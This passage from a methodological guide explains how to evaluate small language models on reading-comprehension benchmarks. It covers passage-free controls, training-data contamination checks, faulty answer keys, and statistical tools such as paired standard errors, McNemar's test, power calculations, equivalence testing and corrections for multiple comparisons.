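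*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) may have accidentally tested small models on RACE without the passages. The prompt printed in the paper has slots for the question and options but not for the passage. The paper reports scores of 69% for Qwen2.5 7B, 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and 45% for the first Mistral 7B, well below those models' other reading scores. If the passages were missing, Qwen could answer more than two thirds of the questions correctly without them.

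### A passage-free score in numbers

In an invented case, model A scores 80% on the 300 questions with their passages and 50% without them, a loss of 30 points, or 37.5% of its accuracy. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses this share to measure how much of a score depends on the context. With four options, however, A would still get about 25% by guessing, so the share could hardly exceed 69% even if every question needed its passage. A lost 30 of the 55 points it had scored above guessing.

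A rough model of A's answers gives a more useful figure. Suppose that, without the passages, A knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.5

and k is one third, or 100 questions. The other 50 right answers were lucky guesses among the remaining 200. With the passages, A gets 240 right. If these include the 100 it already knew, it got 140 of the other 200 right. Its accuracy on questions where the passage matters is therefore 70%, not 80%.

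If model B, which scored 77% with the passages, scores 40% without them, the same calculation gives 60 questions that B could answer without reading or guessing. B got 171 of the other 240 right, or 71%. A's three-point lead disappears because it came from questions A could answer without reading.

These figures are approximate because real models often rule out one or two options instead of either knowing the answer or guessing blindly. A model that could answer without the passage may still have used it. The control measures how much the questions depend on the passage, so a tester can use it to choose better ones. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, rate questions by combining guessability with answerability, which favours questions that readers get right with the text and wrong without it.

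### Questions that a model saw in training

A high score without the passages can also mean that the model saw the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. SQuAD, RACE, BoolQ and DROP have all been free to download since 2019 or earlier, and copies are easy to find on the web, where developers collect much of their training text. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that researchers have found benchmark examples in C4, a large public collection of web text for training language models.

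A model can have more or less exposure to a test's material during training. SQuAD and BoolQ take their passages from Wikipedia, which nearly every language model is trained on, so a model may have learned the facts without being trained on any of the questions. It gains more if the training text also included the questions and their answers. Developers can also legitimately train a model on a dataset's training questions, which teaches it the style of the test even if it is never trained on the test set.

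The most direct check for contamination is to search the training text for runs of words from the test. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) credits the developers of GPT-3 with an early version in 2020. The length of the run is a compromise, because short runs match by accident and long runs miss copies with a few words changed. The search also misses translations, whatever the length. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which further training on translated benchmarks raised models' scores on the English originals.

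Without the training text, a tester can check whether a model has memorised a question only by prompting the model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used two kinds of prompt on 513 MMLU questions. The first hid a wrong option, identified the right answer, and had the model supply the hidden option's original wording. The second hid the longest important word in the question for the model to fill in. The study flagged a question as contaminated if the model recovered at least half of the option's words or the exact missing word.

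A model that supplies "The watch had stopped" as the missing option in the ferry question probably saw that question in training. The word probe gives weaker evidence, because in "Why did Ines keep looking at her watch?" it would hide "looking", which any competent model can fill in. The probes can also miss contamination, because a model may have memorized the right answer but not the wrong ones.

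### What rewritten questions have shown

If a model has memorised the wording of a test, its score should fall when someone rewrites the questions. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, including RACE, and left the answer options unchanged. They tested 34 models, many of them small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Most scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower and only one scored higher.

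Memorisation is one explanation for a drop in accuracy on paraphrased benchmarks, but a paraphrase can also be less clear than the original. Older benchmarks tended to show this drop in more models, as one would expect if models had seen them more often, but the trend was not statistically significant with only six benchmarks.

*None of the Others* (2025) changed the options instead, so that a model could no longer succeed by recalling the right one. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on a private set of exam questions. The larger fall on MMLU is consistent with memorisation. But accuracy fell nearly as much on the private questions, which models are unlikely to have seen, so most of the fall must have another cause, probably that the new format is harder.

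The clearest measurement for a small model comes from deliberate exposure. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new programming tasks, some involving databases and others Python, with four options each. The right choice depended on an arbitrary private fact that the task gave no hint of. For each kind of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra parameters) for Mistral 7B Instruct. Each adapter learned the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had one adapter that had seen its fact and one that had not.

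Without exposure to the original tasks, accuracy was about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure raised it by 3.2 points on database tasks and 7.2 points on Python tasks. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 7.5 points. After deeper changes to the structure of the tasks, they were 3.3 and 2.8 points. A model can therefore keep its advantage from exposure when the wording changes, so a steady score on paraphrases doesn't prove that it was never exposed to the originals.

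A tester cannot correct a RACE score by subtracting these gains, because the tasks involve code rather than passages and each adapter saw every fact 64 times. Still, a gain of 3 points is as large as the difference between models A and B.

### Why the question usually stays open

Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI publish their models' parameters but not the full text they trained them on, so outsiders can't search that text for overlap with the test. The developers could run this search, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that they should publish the results.

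Indirect evidence rarely establishes whether a model answered from memory. A higher score on questions the model has seen is weak evidence, because those questions may differ in difficulty or popularity from the ones it hasn't seen. Singh adds that later training can hide the signs of memorisation. Even if a model can recite a question verbatim, it may not have needed its memory to answer it.

Publication dates help more in judging whether a model has already seen an article, because many developers state a knowledge cutoff, the date up to which they collected training text. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) compared articles from before and after each model's cutoff, but they warn that a later publication date doesn't prove a model never saw an article. Developers may update a model after its stated cutoff or use sources they haven't documented.

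Testers of open-weight models can largely avoid that problem by using passages written after the model's release, because the downloaded parameters don't change. For example, a tester can take 300 news articles from the past month and write one question about each. The hidden-passage control is still necessary, because new articles often repeat old facts. The law firm's questions about its own contracts have a similar advantage, as long as the firm never publishes them or sends them to an outside provider that might train on them.

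### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 250 random questions from each of three reading-comprehension sets. One of the sets, HotpotQA, has questions whose answers require facts from more than one passage. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong, removing badly written questions and correcting wrong answer keys.

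| Dataset | Badly written questions | Wrong keys | Share of models' errors due to the benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66 (26%) | 6 (2.4%) | 91 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86 (34%) | 4 (1.6%) | 82 |
| DROP | 41 (16%) | 6 (2.4%) | 77 |

These counts are minimums, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model agreed with the key. With 6 wrong keys in 250, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of wrong keys in the full dataset is 1.1% to 5.1%.

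Ambiguity was far more common than plain error. Many questions had more acceptable answers than anyone could list. Some of SQuAD 2.0's deliberately unanswerable questions made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowd worker wrote by changing "is" to "isn't". Models averaged 56 errors on the original 250 SQuAD questions and 10 on the 164 that remained.

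The audit covered only questions with open answers. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem of correct answers worded differently from the key, so RACE and Belebele may well have fewer faults, but their answer keys can still be wrong. Most of the models were also much larger than 14 billion parameters. Small models make more real mistakes, so faults in the benchmark account for a smaller share of their errors.

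Another way to find wrong answer keys is to compare many models' right and wrong answers. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. A question that strong models miss and weak ones get right probably has a wrong answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged suspicious questions this way and then reviewed them. Some errors had been carried over from older benchmarks into newer ones, whose makers had assumed the original keys were correct.

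### Why 3% wrong keys matter more near 95%

Suppose that 3% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, which is 9 keys in 300, and that they are scattered at random. If a model's true accuracy is p, it scores 0.97p on the questions with good keys. On the others, a right answer gets no mark, but a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of matching the wrong key. The expected score is

0.97p + 0.03 × (1 − p)/3 = 0.01 + 0.96p

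| In 300 questions | True accuracy 95% | True accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 92.2% | 58.6% |
| Answers marked wrong | 23.4 | 124.2 |
| Right answers among these | 8.6 | 5.4 |

At 60% accuracy, only about 4% of the answers marked wrong are really right, and errors in the answer key hardly affect our view of the model. At 95%, the share is 37%, so anyone who reads through the errors to learn what the model can't do will spend more than a third of the effort on correct answers.

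By the same formula, randomly scattered wrong keys shrink the difference between two models by only 4%, whatever their accuracy. The danger for comparisons is a model that has memorised all 300 keys, including the wrong ones. It would score 100% on this test, while a perfect reader would score 97%. A score above 97%, the rate of correct keys, should therefore make a tester suspicious.

### Whether the questions match the intended use

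A test can have sound questions and still be the wrong test. In another invented breakdown, 200 of the 300 questions ask for facts stated in the passage and 100 require an inference. Model A gets 176 of the factual questions and 64 of the inferences right. Model B gets 160 and 71. A leads by 3 points overall. For a law firm whose questions are four fifths inference, the weighted scores are

A: 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 64% = 68.8%

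B: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 71% = 72.8%

B now leads by 4 points. But the new weights raise A's standard error from 2.3 to 3.9 points, because most of each score now depends on 100 questions.

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) gave the questions in four benchmarks many different sets of weights. The benchmark closest to reading comprehension was ANLI, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. When they grouped questions by which models got them right and changed the weights within the groups, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. With 100,000 sets of random weights, accuracy on three of the benchmarks varied by up to 10%, and the top two models on ANLI changed places in about half of the trials. On CNN/Daily Mail,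 a set of news articles to summarise, the order almost never changed.

The random weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because they move a score about as much as drawing a new sample of questions would. With ANLI's 1,200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the typical shift is 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce a range of about 10 points over 100,000 trials. The swaps on ANLI mostly show that the top two models were nearly tied. The grouped weights are more informative about what the benchmark contains, but like the random weights, they don't correspond to anyone's actual use.

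A tester who already trusts a ranking of some models for the intended use can weight the questions to reproduce that ranking. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) used the answers of 4,364 models to learn such weights. Few people testing five models on 300 questions have a trusted ranking to start from.

There is also good evidence that models often keep the same ranking when the test changes. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, used SQuAD's procedure to write four new test sets and ran over 100 existing systems on them. On new Wikipedia passages, F1 differed from the original by only 1.5 points on average, although researchers had been competing on SQuAD for years. On newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, it fell by 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points. Yet a straight line relating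 the old scores to the new ones explained 89% to 99% of the variation, depending on the test set.

Lunardi and colleagues found the same stability across their paraphrases. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order, leaving ties aside. Some disagreement between tests may also come from how well each model knows the format. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), rankings on two sets of mathematics problems differed substantially but agreed better after every model had the same kind of test preparation.

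The SQuAD study and the paraphrase study both compared models of widely different quality. Averages in the paraphrase study ran from 24% to 87%. Over such a range, most pairs of models are far enough apart to keep their order on almost any reasonable test. The pairs that swap are likely to be the close ones, which are the pairs that people choosing between small models care about. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B swapped order between NAEP and RACE.

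## Testing the difference between two models

On the 300 invented questions, model A scored 80% and model B 77%. Each score contains sampling error, so A's lead of 3.0 points does too. Checking whether the two models' confidence intervals overlap, a common way to judge such a lead, ignores much of the information in the answers to the 300 questions.

### Overlapping intervals

A's Wilson interval runs from 75.1% to 84.1% and B's from 71.9% to 81.4%. The overlap doesn't show that the models are equally accurate, because intervals can overlap even when chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the estimates. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two estimates with 95% intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would occur only about 3%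 of the time.

Overlap is too strict a test because it adds the two errors together at full size. The simple 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 9.3 points for A and B. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent and would partly cancel. The standard error of the difference would then be

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.31² + 2.43²) = 3.4 points

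and a gap of 6.6 points would be enough. *Contrasting Diversity Values* suggests a rough repair. In its simulations of independent samples, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that the overlap of 84% intervals came closest to matching a proper test at the 5% level. That corrects the arithmetic, but it still treats the models as if they had answered different questions.

A and B answered the same questions, and their totals don't show how often they disagreed. The totals of 240 and 231 could have come from any of these results, among others:

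| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 21 | 2.4 | 0.26 |
| 69 | 60 | 3.8 | 0.48 |

The p-value, explained below, is small when chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result. The scores and their intervals are the same in every row. In the top row, A correctly answers every question that B does and nine more, which is strong evidence that A is better. In the bottom row, the models disagree on 129 questions, and chance could easily produce a lead of nine.

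### The paired standard error

A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models' marks on each question, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. Let b be the number of questions that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right, and n the total. The average difference is (b − c)/n = 9/300 = 0.03, which is A's lead.

Every discordant question has a squared difference of 1, so the average square is (b + c)/n = 51/300 = 0.17. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

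V = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² = 0.17 − 0.0009 = 0.1691

SE(paired) = √(V/n) = √(0.1691/300) = 0.0237, or 2.4 points

The 95% interval for A's lead is therefore 3.0 ± 4.7 points, or −1.7 to +7.7. The unpaired standard error would have given −3.6 to +9.6.

Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. If the 300 questions happen to be easy ones, both scores rise and the difference hardly changes. Miller writes the paired standard error in terms of the correlation r between the two models' marks:

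SE(paired)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

For A and B, r is 0.50, so pairing halves the variance. An unpaired test would need about 600 questions per model to reach the same precision. Pairing increases the variance only if one model tends to succeed where the other fails, as in the bottom row of the table above. If questions share passages, the tester should calculate a clustered standard error from the differences.

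### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks how surprising the split of the discordant questions would be if the two models were equally accurate. In that case, each of the 51 discordant questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The other 249 questions favour neither model and drop out. The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as 30 to 21, in either direction:

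p = 2 × Σ C(51, k)/2⁵¹, for k from 0 to 21

where C(51, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 51. The result is 0.26. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is 0.05 or less. With 51 discordant questions, that would take a split of at least 33 to 18, or a lead of 5 points.

A shortcut for large samples is to compute z = (b − c)/√(b + c). For A and B, z is 9/√51 = 1.26, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.21 on the bell curve. A third version, the mid-p test, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. That probability is 0.05 here, so the mid-p value is also 0.21.

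Textbooks often recommend the exact version for small samples because its false alarm rate never exceeds 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that it misses real differences as a result. They calculated error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities, with 10 to 100 pairs in each sample. The exact test's false alarm rate never rose above 3.7%. The shortcut exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never by more than 0.4 points, and the mid-p test never exceeded 5%. They therefore recommend the mid-p test. The choice can matter in close cases, such as a cancer trial with 22 discordant patients, split 16 to 6, where the exact test gave a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test gave 0.035. For A and B, every version leads to the same conclusion.

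### What the result permits

The interval of −1.7 to +7.7 points is consistent with a substantial lead for A, no difference, or a small lead for B. It gives little support to a lead for B of 3 points or more. The data fit a lead for A of about 3 points best, and they fit values near the middle of the interval better than values near its ends.

The p-value of 0.26 is the probability of getting data at least this uneven if the two models were equally good. It doesn't mean that the models have a 26% chance of being equally good, or that A has a 74% chance of being better. As Greenland and colleagues stress, the p-value also depends on every other assumption behind the test, including that the questions are a random sample and that nobody chose this comparison because of its result.

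A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that A is better, which is what most testers want to know. A is the more accurate model if p, its long-run share of wins on the discordant questions, is more than one half. With a uniform prior for p, the posterior after 30 wins and 21 losses is a Beta distribution proportional to p³⁰(1 − p)²¹. The part of this distribution above one half is the probability that A is the better model, given that prior, and it comes to 89%.

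The prior matters more here than it did for a single score. A tester who expected the two models to be very close might choose a prior equivalent to having already seen 100 discordant questions split evenly between them. The same data would then give a probability of only 77% that A is the better model.

Bowyer and colleagues describe a version that needs only the totals. It draws thousands of accuracies from each model's posterior and counts how often model A's accuracy is higher. This gives about 81% for 240 and 231 right answers, lower than 89% because it ignores the pairing. They also describe a paired version that estimates the correlation between the models, and recommend it for small tests, where the simple paired interval contains the true difference less often than it should.

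For someone who must pick one of the two models today and cares only about accuracy, 89% is a good enough reason to pick A. If that is a mistake, the loss is probably a point or two of accuracy. Publishing the claim that A is better than B at reading comprehension requires stronger evidence.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

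To be significant, an observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is δ, the observed gaps from repeated samples follow a bell curve around δ, and 80% of them are above δ − 0.84 × SE. The test therefore has 80% power when δ − 0.84 × SE equals 1.96 × SE, which means that δ must be 2.80 standard errors. Substituting √(V/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives

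n = 7.85 × V/δ²

V is very close to the share of discordant questions. With V = 0.1691, from the invented example, detecting a true gap of 3 points takes about 1,475 questions, while 300 questions are enough to detect a gap of about 6.7 points. The next table uses the same V throughout. Its unpaired column assumes that each model answers a separate set of questions.

| True gap (points) | Questions needed, paired | Questions needed per model, unpaired | Power with 300 paired questions (%) |
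|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,270 | 26,460 | 7 |
| 2 | 3,320 | 6,610 | 13 |
| 3 | 1,475 | 2,940 | 24 |
| 5 | 530 | 1,060 | 56 |
| 10 | 130 | 260 | 99 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many questions. RACE's test set, with 4,934 questions, is big enough to detect a gap of 2 points between models like these but not a gap of 1 point.

With 24% power, two testers can easily appear to contradict each other. If the true gap between the two models is 3 points and each tester draws their own 300 questions, there is a 37% chance that one will report a significant difference and the other won't.

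Models that behave more alike have fewer discordant questions, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so smaller accuracy gaps between them can be detected. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, found that giving a model extra evidence changed whether it was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. With 200 questions, a test can detect gaps of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points at those rates, compared with 8.2 points when 17% of questions are discordant. A tester comparing a model with its own compressed version can expect a similar advantage.

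A pilot test can estimate the share of discordant questions in advance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of systems that had competed on SQuAD 2.0 and found a correlation of 0.99 between their rates of agreement on the development set and on the test set, but those rates came from thousands of questions. If a pilot of 100 questions finds 17 discordant ones, the 95% interval for the share is 11% to 26%, and detecting a 3-point difference could take anywhere from about 950 to 2,200 questions.

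Wang gives a rule for estimating the variance of the difference without a pilot. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, this variance was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's marks, where p is the accuracy. It would be twice as large if the two models' right answers were unrelated. For accuracies around 78.5%, the rule gives 0.785 × 0.215 = 0.17, which happens to match the invented example. The rule works less well when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, because their answers are then nearly unrelated.

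Miller gets 969 questions instead of 1,475 for a similar case, also with a gap of 3 points and 80% power. Miller uses the same formula but a variance of 1/9, or 0.111. The marks in that example are probabilities of the correct answer, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and these vary less than marks of 0 or 1.

The figure of 1/9 doesn't quite follow from Miller's assumptions. Each model's marks have a variance of 1/12, and with the stated correlation of 0.5 the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. That would reduce the requirement to about 727 questions. A variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. Miller's broader advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, though 1,000 may be too few for ordinary right-or-wrong marks.

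Averaging several sampled answers to each question also increases statistical power. Miller calculates a smallest detectable gap of 13.2 points with 198 questions, a variance between questions of 1/9, and one sampled answer per question from each model. With ten answers per question, the gap falls to 7.5 points. On 500 software tasks, Wang compares two versions of a model in training. An unpaired analysis found no clear difference. Pairing gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive stages of training raised this to 3.5.

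The gap in the formula should be chosen before the test, as the smallest one that would matter to the tester. Using the observed gap afterward doesn't help because, as Card and colleagues explain, the resulting power is only the p-value in another form. They also warn against adding questions until the result becomes significant. Anyone who keeps checking will eventually get p below 0.05, even if the models are equally good. If A kept winning discordant questions at the same rate, its lead would become significant at about 720 questions. But a test planned with 720 questions has only a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points.

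### Why small tests exaggerate

With 300 questions and a standard error of 2.4 points, a lead is significant only if it is at least 4.7 points. If A's true lead is 3 points, every significant result in A's favour therefore overstates it. These significant leads would average about 6.1 points, twice the true lead. The average over all samples is still 3 points, so the test isn't biased. The exaggeration comes from looking only at the samples with significant results, which, as *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* points out, are not representative of all samples.

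*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* simulated a different test, which compares two averages, and found that significant results overstated the true difference by a factor of about 1.4 when the power was 46% and about 1.8 when it was 22%. Card and colleagues simulated McNemar's test itself, for two models that differ by 2 points and agree on 90% of questions. Significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 with 500 questions, where the power was about 25%, but by a factor of only 1.1 with 2,000 questions, where the power was nearly 80%.

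When the true gap is very small, the worse model can come out significantly ahead. If A's true lead were 1 point, about 7% of 300-question tests would show a significant difference, and one in eight of those would put B ahead.

Readers have reason to be wary of surprising leads in small published tests. If several testers each compare two similar models on 300 questions, and only those with significant results write them up, readers will see leads of 5 to 8 points when the true lead may be only 2 or 3. Repeating a test with more questions will then tend to give a smaller lead, even though nobody made a mistake.

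### "Not significant" and "equal"

It is just as wrong to conclude from a p-value of 0.26 that A and B are equally good. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), Qwen3-30B scored 10.0% and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 6.8% on 268 hard research questions. McNemar's test gave p = 0.52, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* similarly says that in long-video QA, "no significant difference" on 200 questions "establishes very little".

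Several non-significant results don't prove equality either. Greenland and colleagues point out that five independent studies that each give p = 0.10 have a combined p-value of 0.01.

To support a claim that two models are equally good, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and then tries to rule out anything larger. This takes two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Suppose that the margin for A and B is 5 points:

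- If A's true lead were 5 points, an observed lead of 3 or less would be 0.84 standard errors too low, which has a probability of 0.20.
- If B's true lead were 5 points, an observed lead for A of 3 or more would be 3.4 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 0.0004.

The tester can call the models equivalent only if both probabilities are below 0.05, and one is 0.20. Checking whether the 90% interval for A's lead lies entirely within the margin gives the same result. The interval runs from −0.9 to +6.9 points, which extends beyond 5. The data therefore show neither a difference between the models nor equivalence to within 5 points. The models would pass with a margin of 7 points, but few people would call models 7 points apart equally good.

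Showing that two models are equally accurate to within a chosen margin takes about as many questions as showing that they differ. If the models have the same accuracy and disagree on 17% of questions, a test needs about 580 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points, and about 1,620 within 3 points. The tester must choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough to show equivalence.

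Some decisions need only one of the two tests. If model B runs on a cheaper computer, a law firm may only want to know that B is no more than 5 points worse than A. The probability for that test is 0.20, so the firm can't yet be confident that B is within this limit.

With enough questions, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If A led by 1 point on 20,000 questions, again with 17% of them discordant, the 95% interval would be 0.4 to 1.6 points. A would almost certainly be better, but hardly anyone using the two models would notice the difference.

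### When only the totals are available

Most published results give each model's score but not its answers to individual questions. An unpaired test is the safe choice in that case, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses one for this reason when comparing published MMLU scores. Models nearly always tend to get the same questions right, which makes the unpaired standard error too large. A gap that is significant without pairing would therefore almost certainly be significant with it.

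In the earlier NAEP results, for example, Llama 3.1 8B got 221 of the 240 questions right and Qwen2.5 7B got 216, a 2.1-point lead for Llama. The unpaired interval is −3.0 to +7.2 points. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the difference is about that of one model's score, 1.9 points, which narrows the interval to −1.7 to +5.9. The rule gives only a guess at what a paired analysis would find, but both intervals include zero. On RACE, with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen led by 3.8 points, and even the unpaired interval is 2.4 to 5.2. Accounting for shared passages would widen that interval slightly but not bring it near zero.

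None of this helps if the two totals come from reports that used different prompts or different ways of reading the answers, since these differences alone have changed Llama 3.1 8B's RACE score by 11 points. With open-weight models, it is better to download both, run them on the same questions with the same procedure, and keep each model's result on every question.

### Software

The exact McNemar test takes one line of code. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses the function `binomtest` from the free Python library SciPy. For A and B, the call is `binomtest(30, 51, 0.5)`, which gives 0.26. The mid-p value needs only a spreadsheet:

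`=2*BINOM.DIST(21,51,0.5,TRUE)-BINOM.DIST(21,51,0.5,FALSE)`

Chandrahas's evalci, also a Python library, reads the question-by-question results saved by two common benchmarking programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. It offers McNemar's test, a bootstrap, and a permutation test that swaps the two models' marks at random. For right-or-wrong marks, the permutation test is the same as the exact McNemar test, apart from small simulation error. With 25 or more discordant questions, evalci's McNemar test switches from the exact version to a corrected approximation. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both versions because they miss too many real differences. evalci's standard power formula treats the models' results as unrelated, so it overestimates the number of questions needed to compare A and B by a factor of about two, but evalci also has a simulation that allows for correlation. Bowyer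 and colleagues provide a library, bayes_evals, for the Bayesian comparisons.

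## Ranking several models from one question sample

Someone choosing a small model usually compares more than two. Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 80% and answer the same 300 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the scores will differ by chance, and a leaderboard will rank one model first and another last even though all five are equally accurate.

In five independent draws from a bell curve, the largest exceeds the smallest by 2.33 standard deviations on average. If the models' errors were independent, the best score would therefore lead the worst by an average of 5.4 points. But models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the gaps smaller. If the scores have a correlation of r, the expected gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.5, as between models A and B, it is

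2.33 × 2.31 × √0.5 = 3.8 points

A's three-point lead over B is smaller than that. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of equally accurate models, again with 300 questions, 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5.

| Models | Average gap between best and worst score (points) | Average excess of the best score over 80% (points) | Chance that at least one pair differs significantly (%) |
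|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 29 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 63 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 92 |

### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest score among the five equal models averages 81.9%. Each model's score is unbiased on its own, but picking the top one introduces an upward bias, because the model that got luckiest on the sample is the most likely to have the highest score. For the same reason, the lowest score tends to be too low. The bias is smaller when the models differ in true accuracy, and it almost disappears when one model is so far ahead that it would score highest on any sample.

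Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias with a version of the bootstrap. For a test of 300 questions, their program would repeatedly draw 169, rank the models on those, and record how far the winner's score on the 169 exceeds its score on all 300. It would average these excesses over thousands of draws and multiply by √(169/300), because a 300-question test is less noisy than a 169-question one. Drawing 300 questions each time would make the correction too small when models are nearly tied, because accidental gaps in the original scores would count as real differences in the resampling.

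The corrections to the top score on 14 public benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were above 1 point. The largest was for a set of only 50 instruction-following tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

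To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and 0.73 after. In simulations with known accuracies, the correction cut the average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 because ordinary sampling error remained. The method can overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

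A simpler remedy is to test the winner again on 300 new questions. The new score is unbiased because those questions were not used to choose the model. With a large benchmark, this costs a few cents. The law firm with a fixed stock of questions would have to hold some back for the second test, which makes its choice of model less reliable.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of five models takes ten tests. If the models are equally accurate and each test uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 29%. It would be 40% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in four of them.

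The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Suppose the tester adds three invented models, C, D and E, to the original comparison. The five models answer 240, 231, 225, 222 and 201 of the 300 questions correctly, and every pair has the same paired standard error as A and B, 2.37 points. Without a correction, six pairs differ significantly, because all four other models beat E, and A also beats C (p = 0.035) and D (p = 0.011). Under Holm's method, the four wins over E remain significant. The next p-value, 0.011, is above its threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so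 the procedure stops there. The tester can say that E is worse than the others, but can't claim any difference among A, B, C and D.

This protection makes real differences harder to detect. At the strictest of the ten thresholds, a lead must reach 6.7 points instead of 4.7 to be significant, and the chance of detecting a true 3-point gap falls from 24% to 6%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,500 questions instead of 1,475. A tester can reduce this effect by deciding beforehand which comparisons matter. Someone who only wants to know whether any of four new models beats the one already in use needs to correct for only four comparisons.

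Correcting for multiple comparisons can matter even in very large tests. Chandrahas compared the published MMLU scores of nine models, from Llama 3 8B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each based on 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant, though each would have been on its own (p roughly 0.02 to 0.03). The tests were unpaired, and all eight gaps might well have been significant in a paired analysis.

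### Rank intervals and tied groups

A list of ten p-values is hard to read. A rank interval gives the range of places a model could plausibly hold if the tester knew every model's true accuracy. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build these intervals by counting significant results from paired tests with Holm's correction:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

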